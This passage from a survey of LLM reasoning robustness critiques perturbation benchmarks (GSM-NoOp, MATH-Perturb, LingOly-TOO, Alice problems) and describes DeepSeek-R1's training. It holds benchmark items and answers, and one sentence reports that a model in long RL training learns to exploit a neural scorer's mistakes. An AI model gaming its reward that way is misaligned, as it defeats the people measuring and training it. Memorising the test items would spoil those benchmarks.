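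Barker and colleagues started from the 1,885 GSM8K questions that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had answered correctly, and kept 732 altered versions after automatic checks. GPT-OSS-120B solved 87.8% of these, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 80.6%, and Gemma4-31B solved 74.2%. They report these scores as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%.

A starting score of 100% is too high for Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemma4 solved only 1,627 of the 2,000 questions in the full sample, so it can't have solved more than 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right. For DeepSeek-R1, the limit is 88%. Unless the 732 questions were unusually easy, the real drops are at most about 12 points for Gemma4 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

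Even for GPT-OSS, the selection exaggerates the drop, because some of its correct answers were lucky and it would have missed a few of those questions on a second try even if they were unaltered. If it had the same 94% chance of answering every question correctly, almost half of its 12-point drop would come from such misses. On two collections of shorter problems, MAWPS and MultiArith, no model fell more than 3.4 points below 100%.

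New numbers can also make a problem harder without being larger. *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RV-Bench, a test built from 230 problems with five new versions of each. Half come from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and half from the programming site LeetCode. One MATH problem has a right triangle with short sides of 10 and 24. The third side is exactly 26, and the requested cosine is 5/13. In one variant, the short sides are 16 and 10, the third side is about 18.87, and the answer is 0.85 after rounding. The method is the same, but the person who wrote the original chose numbers that work out neatly.

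Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors. DeepSeek-R1's score still fell from 100% on the MATH originals to 92.5% on the variants, and GPT-4o's fell from 83.5% to 76.7%.

DeepSeek-R1 got 43 of the 575 variants wrong, and at least 28 of those errors came from seven of the 115 problems, on each of which it failed at least four of the five versions. A general weakness with new numbers would have spread the errors more evenly. Either DeepSeek-R1 had memorised the answers to these seven problems, or something about the new versions made them much harder, and someone would have to read the new versions to find out which.

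### Irrelevant clauses and the GSM-NoOp dispute

The largest score drops in *GSM-Symbolic* come from a variant called GSM-NoOp, which adds a statement that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer (a "no-op" is a programming instruction that does nothing). In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

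GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1% on GSM-NoOp, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the small model Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and don't understand the mathematics.

The models may instead have understood the question and taken the extra clause as a hint. People who write word problems rarely include a detail for no reason, so a reader could reasonably suppose that the small kiwis don't count.

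*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this explanation, run in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the 2024 paper's authors worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new distractors for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, modelled on the three published examples. They removed the malformed ones and found almost the same drop across all 945 that remained as the 2024 paper had.

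They then had GPT-5.5 label each distractor as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 (12%) as irrelevant. On those questions, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was current when the paper came out. Its recovery on the 117 questions must therefore come from the choice of distractors rather than from two years of progress in AI.

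The sample has only 117 questions, which gives a standard error of 2 points for a model that gets 95% of questions right. The re-run can't rule out a real drop of a few points, but it easily rules out a 30-point drop on questions like these.

The auditors' poor agreement is a more serious problem. Claude Opus 4.6 also labelled the distractors and accepted 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The post gives their agreement as a kappa of 0.32. Kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two auditors would reach by chance:

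κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If both auditors had accepted distractors at random, at rates of 12% and 36%, they would have agreed on about 61% of them. Assuming the kappa of 0.32 refers to the decision to accept or reject, they actually agreed on about 73%. Claude therefore accepted roughly 100 of the 117 distractors that GPT-5.5 accepted, so the two differed mostly in strictness. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on Claude's larger selection of about 340 questions.

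However, both auditors are language models, and a clause that misleads one language model may well look relevant to another. The filter could therefore have removed the distractors that expose a real weakness. For example, one rejected clause was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", but a careful person would probably ignore last month's price when working out the current one.

The 2024 paper has a very similar case. Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper at stated prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview mistakenly took 10% off every price and answered $261.90.

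Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to teach the models to ignore such clauses. They put eight solved examples in the prompt, each a different question with an irrelevant clause that the solution left out. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If the only problem had been that the questions left unclear what the questioner wanted, the examples should have helped. But both models are small, so the result may not hold for GPT-4o.

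Mirzadeh and colleagues answer their critics in an appendix that covers statistics but not ambiguity. The dispute would be easy to settle if Apple released the original questions and a group of people answered them. Until then, ambiguity looks like the main reason for GPT-4o's drop, though probably not the only one. For Phi-3-mini, which lost more than three quarters of its correct answers, genuine confusion probably played a larger part.

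### Changes that defeat the old method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctoral students to alter 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. Simple changes leave the original method usable, while hard changes make it fail with as little editing of the text as possible.

One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

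Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the failures it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple changes and 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. Huang, Guo and colleagues say openly that the hard versions are more difficult, so the 16 points that o1-mini lost can't all count as brittleness.

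To separate the two causes, the researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors on hard versions of problems that it could solve in an easier form. They attributed 8 of the 20 (40%) to memorisation, meaning that the model applied a familiar technique or assumption without checking whether it still held. These errors show brittleness in the proper sense, because the model had the knowledge but misapplied it. With only 20 errors, the estimate is rough, and the true share could be from about 19% to 64%.

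The models were not allowed to run code because many of the problems become trivial with a brute-force search. Showing each model the original problem with its solution helped with the simple changes. With the hard ones, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, and most models gained less than 5%.

In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) kept the questions in a multiple-choice test the same but replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. For example, if the options for 27 + 15 were 32, 41, 42 and 52, the new version would offer 32, 41, 52 and "None of the other answers". Across 16 models, accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, and several large models did worse than random guessing. Recent reasoning models lost much less accuracy.

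Sánchez Salido and colleagues regard this as a test of reasoning when recall is blocked. It doesn't block recall completely, since a model that has memorized the answer 42 can detect that 42 is missing. The change also makes some questions harder, because choosing "none" requires being sure that the other three explanations are wrong, not just comparing four to find the best. A score below chance suggests that a model avoids "none", perhaps because that option is seldom correct in the tests it was trained on.

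They also compared English questions with professional Spanish translations and found minimal differences in scores. Translation changes nearly every word but keeps the task the same, so this is fairly good evidence that these models are not brittle to wording.

### Problems generated by algorithm

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) avoids published questions by generating new instances of 44 tasks, from sorting and counting to Sudoku. A solver program finds all the valid answers. Each task has more than 10^15 possible instances, so even if a model had trained on a trillion of them, the chance that a new instance was among them would be below 0.1%.

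In a test of 101 models, GPT-5 with tools scored 97.3% on the easy tasks, 81.7% on the medium ones and 71.7% on the hard ones. This decline is not evidence of brittleness, because the tasks themselves get harder. For example, the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, so it has 255 moves with 8 disks and 1,023 with 10.

Srivastava and colleagues also point out that models scoring over 90% on fixed benchmarks such as GSM8K score only about 50% on the paper's generated tasks. But those tasks, such as solving a Sudoku, are not altered versions of GSM8K's school word problems. Without original questions to compare against, the test can't measure how much changing a question's form lowers performance.

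A model can be familiar with a task even when the test instances are new. Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 66,000 generated examples and tested them on other examples. Scores rose by 27% to 38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10% to 15% on the hard ones.

Comparing scores with and without tools is more useful for understanding what restores performance. GPT-5 scored 83.6% overall with tools and 66.8% without them, while GPT-5-nano scored 82.0% with tools and 38.1% without them. Most of the improvement came from running code.

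### A checklist for reading a drop

These cases suggest six questions to ask before calling a drop brittleness.

| Possible problem | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Contamination of the originals | Does the drop remain for originals that the model is unlikely to have seen? |
| Ambiguity | Do careful people agree on a single answer to the altered question? |
| Added difficulty | Does the altered question need more steps, or larger or less convenient numbers? |
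| Sampling noise | Is the drop bigger than the difference between two runs on the same questions? |
| Refusals and format errors | Was the reasoning wrong, or did the grader fail to find a correct answer? |
| No human baseline | Do people also do worse on the altered questions? |

*MATH-Perturb* contains a clear case of contamination. Of its 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. After simple changes to the problems, it solved 7.3% of the training group and 7.8% of the test group. Its score fell only on the problems it could have trained on, so it had hardly any ability to solve such problems in the first place.

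GSM-Symbolic also has deliberately harder versions. In one, the price of the phone call drops again after 25 minutes, and another also adds a discount on bills over $10. With both additions, Gemma2-9B's instruction-tuned version fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly more than on the standard variants. The two drops are hard to interpret because the added steps make the questions harder, but o1-preview's score clearly shows that it could handle the change.

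Format errors are easy to overlook. The graders in *GSM-Symbolic* and its re-run take the last number in a response as the answer. If a model wrote that Oliver has 190 kiwis, including 5 small ones, the grader would record 5 as its answer. The worked examples in the prompt, which end with the final answer, should make such errors rare, but irrelevant numbers make them more likely. A model that sensibly asked whether the small kiwis count would also get no credit.

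Long answers can also make a model appear to fail. Barker and colleagues warn that some of the apparent failures they recorded may be responses that the software cut off or could not read. Srivastava and colleagues try to prevent this by making a problem smaller if its solution would take up more than 85% of the text a model can handle, and they flag responses that come close to the limit.

Human baselines are the most neglected item on the list. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect so much variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they did not test children. People also misread questions and are misled by irrelevant details. If students lost 10 points on GSM-NoOp, a model that lost 10 would be no more brittle than they are.

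### Effective robustness

Another way to allow for difficulty is to compare models with one another. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, studied 204 image classifiers and found that a model's accuracy on ordinary test images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. They therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy beyond that prediction:

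effective robustness = acc_OOD − β(acc_ID)

Here acc_ID and acc_OOD are the model's accuracies on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and β is a curve fitted to standard models that predicts acc_OOD from acc_ID. Suppose that standard models that score 90% on the original questions usually score 80% on the altered ones. A model that goes from 90% to 84% then has an effective robustness of +4 points, even though its accuracy fell by 6 points.

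A model can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly if its accuracy is low on both sets but higher than expected on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that results from an intervention such as a new training method. A useful intervention should improve both kinds of robustness, and few of the models they tested did.

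We can apply the idea to the hard changes in *MATH-Perturb*. Three of its 18 models are reasoning models, and the other 15 can serve as the standard. The fit uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for an accuracy p, because a straight line through plain percentages could predict scores above 100%. The fitted line is

log-odds(hard) = 0.95 · log-odds(original) − 1.13

| Reasoning model | Originals | Predicted after hard changes | Actual | Effective robustness |
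|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 67.6% | 72.4% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 77.6% | 78.1% | +0.6 |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 82.0% | 78.5% | −3.5 |

The average is close to zero, and with 279 problems each actual score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. These early reasoning models scored about as well on the hard changes as their scores on the originals would suggest. The comparison is rough, since two of the three models scored higher on the originals than any of the 15 used for the fit. On ThinkBench, reasoning models had smaller relative gaps than the others, but they also started from higher scores.

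Effective robustness cancels out whatever affects all models equally, including added difficulty and ambiguous questions. For the same reason, it can't detect a weakness that all the models share. It also depends on the original scores being sound, because a model that has memorised the original questions will fall below the line just as a brittle one would.

### Shift among real users

All of these tests of language models use changes constructed by researchers, and the results may not carry over to ordinary use. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) cites evidence that image models robust to artificial distortions are not necessarily robust to natural shifts.

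In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) looked for natural shift in WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the English prompts by date, by type of user (early or late adopters, heavy or light users) and by place. They then fine-tuned three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B, on one group's prompts and their WildChat responses, and tested them on prompts from another group. In total, they used 81 fine-tuned models to compare 192 pairs of groups.

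GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of an "oracle" and judged which were better. The oracle was a copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on prompts from the group used for testing.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost to oracle | Won against oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

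MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap, and is close to 1 when they are alike. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other. The prompts clearly do shift over time, with later ones tending to be longer and more detailed. One from the fourth period asks for sentences with the word "impartial", while one from the ninth gives instructions for writing image prompts in a set format.

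Seegmiller and Preum report that models lost an average of 73% of their comparisons with the oracle, which is not the same as a 73% drop in accuracy. Two equally good models would each lose about 40% of comparisons, and the remaining 20% or so would be ties. Models trained on older prompts lost 44%, so they were only at a slight disadvantage. The test design also made a small difference more likely, because the oracle's data came from all periods up to the test, including the earlier ones.

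The results for users and places are far more lopsided, and they don't match the size of the measured shift. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often across user types. Seegmiller and Preum take this to mean that the ability to follow instructions transfers poorly between groups. But a win rate of 2% is surprisingly low for two models that share a base and differ only in the prompts used to fine-tune them, and GPT-4o was the only judge. Human judges should check a sample of these comparisons before anyone relies on them.

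Even if the judgements are right, they measure something broader than brittleness. Different people ask for different things, so their prompts differ in the knowledge a good answer requires as well as in wording. The comparison also shows how much a small model gains from fine-tuning on its own users' prompts, not how much accuracy a leading model loses on new ones.

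## DeepSeek-R1 on unfamiliar problems

R1 became a standard test case for reasoning models because DeepSeek released its weights in January 2025 and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in Nature. Anyone can download and test the model, and the downloaded weights never change, whereas companies often update or withdraw the models they offer online.

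R1 can also be compared with DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek built both models from the same pretrained network, which has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Any advantage R1 has over V3 must therefore come from its later training and longer answers.

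### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the pretrained network, without any example solutions to imitate. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. A program then scored the answers by fixed rules, such as comparing a final mathematical answer with the correct one or running code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to score the answers, because they had found that a model in a long training run learns to exploit the scoring network's mistakes.

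The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If r_i is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. (Other parts of the algorithm limit how far one update can move the model.)

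This kind of RL can therefore strengthen a method only if the model already uses it occasionally. Guo and colleagues similarly write that the pretrained model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions from which RL could pick out the good ones.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several answers raised this to 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try alternatives without anyone showing it how.

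These answers were hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the pretrained network and trained R1 in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. RL as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, on the best of the model's own solutions and on other material such as writing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, puts the total at about 800,000 examples.
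4. RL on reasoning and general questions, with a neural judge of helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. The scores below are percentages, except for Codeforces, a programming competition site, where the score is the model's percentile.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 (stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
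| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces | 80.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

The two programming tests show how narrow the benefits of RL can be. R1-Zero reached the 80th percentile on Codeforces, whose problems resemble the ones it trained on, but it solved only 12.2% of Aider-Polyglot. Its trouble with following instructions probably lowered its score there. Guo and colleagues credit the biggest improvement on Aider-Polyglot, which came in stage 3, to new training material that included software engineering data. They also concede that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, where RL had been too slow to use at scale.

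R1 is also sensitive to its prompt. Worked examples helped GPT-4 with base-nine addition, but Guo and colleagues found that including examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse. They recommend stating the problem and the required format, without examples.

### New values: Alice and her friends

When ThinkBench changed the wording of old competition questions, R1 lost 10.0% of its accuracy and V3 lost 18.8%. R1 had more trouble with a much easier problem whose versions differ in only a few details.

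Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, use the name "Alice in Wonderland problem" for this question: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The problem had been public since May 2024, so R1 could have been trained on it. They therefore tested reasoning models on newer variants, the simplest of which is about friends.

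In one of the six versions, Alice has three male friends and six female friends. All ten people are friends with one another and have no other friends. The question is how many female friends one of the men has. He has the six women and Alice, so the answer is 7.

| Version | Male friends | Female friends | Mentioned first | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | Men | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Women | 3 |
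| 3 | 1 | 4 | Women | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Men | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Men | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | Women | 6 |

R1 was right 58.8% of the time on average, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024, whose problems are far harder. V3 and the other large non-reasoning models each averaged well below 20% over this problem and two longer ones. R1's later training therefore helped a great deal, but its accuracy still varied widely from one version of the problem to the next.

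Nezhurina and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on the original problem about siblings was close to 0% when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and close to 100% when she had four brothers and one sister. They ran each version 60 times, so chance would rarely move a score by more than about 13 points.

The models failed because they could not reliably take the brother's point of view and count Alice as a sister, not because of the arithmetic. One control question describes the same kind of family but asks how many girls there are in total. The answer is again M + 1, and models that had scored near zero on the original problem got the control question right almost every time. These controls used models from 2024 rather than R1.

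### Are the versions really equivalent?

Nezhurina and colleagues say that every version is equally difficult because only the numbers change. But the versions also differ in whether men or women are mentioned first, which could affect a model that relies on word order.

Word order doesn't seem to be the main cause, though. In *Alice in Wonderland*, an earlier version of the paper, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) added the redundant sentence "Alice is female" to the sibling problem. GPT-4o then solved versions 2 and 4 nearly every time but did much worse on versions 1 and 3. Versions 2 and 4 mention the sexes in opposite orders, but in both, Alice has only one or two sisters.

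OpenAI's o1-preview showed a similar pattern on a longer problem about colleagues, scoring below 60% when Alice had six female colleagues and above 80% when she had one. Smaller groups may be slightly easier to keep track of, although the difference would hardly matter to a person. Only a few results show this pattern, and confirming it would require testing many more numbers.

The sampling temperature may also have exaggerated the swings. Nezhurina and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model strongly favor its most likely next token. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two possible next tokens to the power 1/T. If a model prefers the right number by 55 to 45, the odds at a temperature of 0.1 become (55/45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1, and it gives the right number 88% of the time. If it prefers the wrong number by the same margin, it is right only 12%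 of the time, so a small change in preference can cause a large change in measured accuracy.

They report that other settings did not change the main pattern. The calculation applies to a single choice, whereas R1 makes thousands before it answers. Even so, the swings don't show that a model understands one version perfectly and another not at all.

### When more attempts don't help

Majority voting raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, but it would lower accuracy on some versions of the Alice problem. When Alice has four sisters and the correct answer is 5, GPT-4o and other non-reasoning models most often answered 4. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

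A smaller model in the R1 family seems to have had an extreme form of this problem. DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning examples. It scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 but 0.3% on the friends problem. Guessing a random number from 1 to 10 would score higher, so the model was probably making the same mistake nearly every time.

Another model from the Qwen2.5 family, s1.1-32B, scored 69.8% on the friends problem, higher than R1. Its makers had fine-tuned it on only 1,000 solutions generated by R1, without any RL. But s1.1-32B was less robust than R1 on ThinkBench, so robustness to one kind of change evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

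Nezhurina and colleagues also found that models trained only by imitation and models trained with RL had swings of about the same size. RL may have been needed to create a model such as R1, but it did not make R1 noticeably steadier than the models trained to imitate its solutions.

Training a model on the test problem itself can raise its score without a similar gain on related problems. Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the sibling problem, and its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions. It still did poorly on a closely related problem, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The model had learned to answer one template, so its score on that template was weak evidence of its ability to work out who is related to whom.

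### Longer problems

One of the harder variants asks how many cousins Alice's sister has. Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's sister has no children but has six nephews and nieces. Three of these are Alice and her siblings, which leaves three cousins. Her father's brother has two sons and five nephews and nieces. Three of those five are again Alice and her siblings, so there are four cousins on that side and seven in total.

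In the earlier version of their paper, Nezhurina and colleagues reported that V3 got about 10% or less of these problems right. o1-preview was right nearly every time, but the smaller o1-mini almost never was. The wording may mislead some models, because "She also has 1 sister" comes right after a sentence about Alice's mother, and "She" could refer to either of them. o1-preview's success shows that a reader can work out the intended meaning, but the ambiguity may explain some of the other models' errors.

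Most of the reasoning models with about 32 billion weights averaged between 30% and 60% across the cousins, colleagues and friends problems, and Nezhurina and colleagues describe the best of them as comparable with R1. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70%, and their scores varied only a little between versions of the problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that these two models were trained on similar problems. If they were not, some reasoning models had largely overcome this weakness by January 2025, when R1 came out.

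These variants are harder than the original, but the versions of each variant are about equally difficult. Nezhurina and colleagues contrast this with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which varies both the difficulty of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and the length of its solution.

A longer puzzle can greatly lower a model's success rate even if its accuracy per move stays the same. A model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 and never notices a mistake would complete the 255 moves of the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time, but the 1,023 moves of the 10-disk puzzle only 36% of the time.

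### Respelled languages

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing models on new rules, because the solver must work out how an unknown language functions from a few examples. It uses 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives phrases in a little-known language with English translations, and asks for translations of new phrases. The problems require no knowledge of the language, but a model that knows it can answer without working out the rules. To prevent this, Khouja, Yang and colleagues rewrote the spelling of each language up to six times and removed its name.

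They could not swap letters at random, because the spelling often carries the pattern the solver has to find. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, and -suz after o or u. "Evsiz" means homeless, from "ev" (house), and "tuzsuz" means without salt, from "tuz". Swapping e with o and i with u throughout gives "ovsuz" and "tizsiz", which no longer look Turkish but still follow the same suffix rule. If we swapped only e and o, "evsiz" would become "ovsiz" and the vowels would lose their natural grouping.

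The first version of *LingOly-TOO* (2025) named R1, o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the leading models that struggled with these problems. The 2026 version reports results for a later DeepSeek model, V3.1-Terminus, instead of R1. The highest score was about 59% on the original problems and 48%, by GPT-5, on the respelled ones. V3.1-Terminus also scored higher on the original problems than on the respelled ones.

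Neither version compares R1 with V3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows an even closer comparison because the same model can run with or without a long chain of thought. It scored 44% on the respelled problems when it reasoned first and 30% when it did not. More reasoning also helped o3-mini with the unfamiliar languages. It scored 31% at its high reasoning setting and 13% at its low one, although at the low setting it returned an empty response to 1,208 of the 6,995 items.

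### What the respelling takes away

A lower score on respelled problems could mean that a model reasons less well when the text looks strange. It could also mean that the original score was too high because the model knew the language.

Khouja and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing the examples that a solver needs. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Respelling also lowered scores most in widely spoken languages. The average score across the models fell by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 57 on the Italian one.

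ThinkBench's contamination formula can also estimate how much knowledge would explain the whole drop. If a model scores 0.48 by reasoning alone, it must know the answers to about 21% of the questions to reach 0.59. A leading model could plausibly answer a fifth of these questions from its knowledge of the languages. If so, respelling removes a shortcut, and there is no lost reasoning to restore.

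Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the drop. Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before the problems appeared online, and four models still scored lower on the respelled versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned before answering, fell from 25% to 20%, and GPT-4o fell from 16% to 9%. A model can still know the language in a puzzle it has never seen. But five problems are too few to measure the size of the effect.

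People also found the respelled problems harder. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 adults one problem each from a set of six easy ones, and those who got a respelled version scored 5.8 percentage points lower (p = 0.059, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 12 points). On the same six problems, the models' average fell from 45% to 37%, but reasoning models lost only about as much as people did, so by this measure they were no more brittle than humans, at least on easy problems. However, the human scores were mostly near zero, so 5.8 points may have been a large proportional drop.

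Khouja and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts only the worst result from the six respelled versions of each question. GPT-5 falls from 48% to 29% on this measure, and they take the drop as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But taking the worst of six results lowers the score of any solver whose results vary between versions. Questions have about six parts on average, and a solver with an independent 48% chance of getting each part right in each version would score about 23%. Real questions differ in difficulty, which reduces the role of luck, but a good part of GPT-5's drop could still be ordinary inconsistency.

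Another possible cause is the way models break text into tokens. They often read a common word as a single token but split a strange spelling into awkward pieces. When Khouja and colleagues made the model Aya-23-35B read one character at a time, its scores fell on both the original and the respelled problems, so tokenization did not seem to be the cause. But the model scored only 8.7% on the originals before the change, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

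Hints restored some accuracy without changing the weights. Khouja and colleagues wrote solution steps for two of the problems and gave them to four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The average score on the respelled versions rose from 66% to 76%. The models could use a good plan even when the spelling was unfamiliar, but the plan came from a person who had already solved the problem.

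### R1's successors

R1 is almost two years old, and its results are a poor guide to current models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* tested models on new problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the official jury graded some of the answers by the rules used for human contestants, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. The challenge did not measure the effect of respelling, so the gap that LingOly-TOO found could still exist. But a model that scores this well on new problems must be able to work out a good deal of unfamiliar grammar.

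Models have also made progress on new rules in the ARC-AGI tests. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games. ARC Prize's *Results* for late 2026 include a DeepSeek model from October and three leading models from November.

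| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

DeepSeek's model is close to the leaders when it is given all the examples at the start, but far behind when it has to discover the rules by acting. This might reflect its training, its size or how it keeps track of a long game. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but the other three models' results show that today's AI systems can handle both kinds of novelty.

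## What goes wrong inside the model

DeepSeek-R1 could solve most of a difficult mathematics exam and still miscount Alice's friends. Accuracy scores can't explain why, so researchers have looked for causes in how models read, calculate and keep track of text. Some causes may come from a particular model's training, and different training could remove them. Others may come from the transformer, the network design behind almost all of the models discussed so far. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates the representation of every token using the tokens before it.

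### A preference for probable text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) traced some failures to the next-word prediction that models learn in pretraining. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 simple tasks. One was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. In rot-13 the shift is 13 places, so "Jryy" decodes to "Well".

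GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. Given the same sentence in rot-12, which shifts each letter 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". People use rot-13 to hide spoilers on internet forums, and it is more than 100 times as common online as rot-12.

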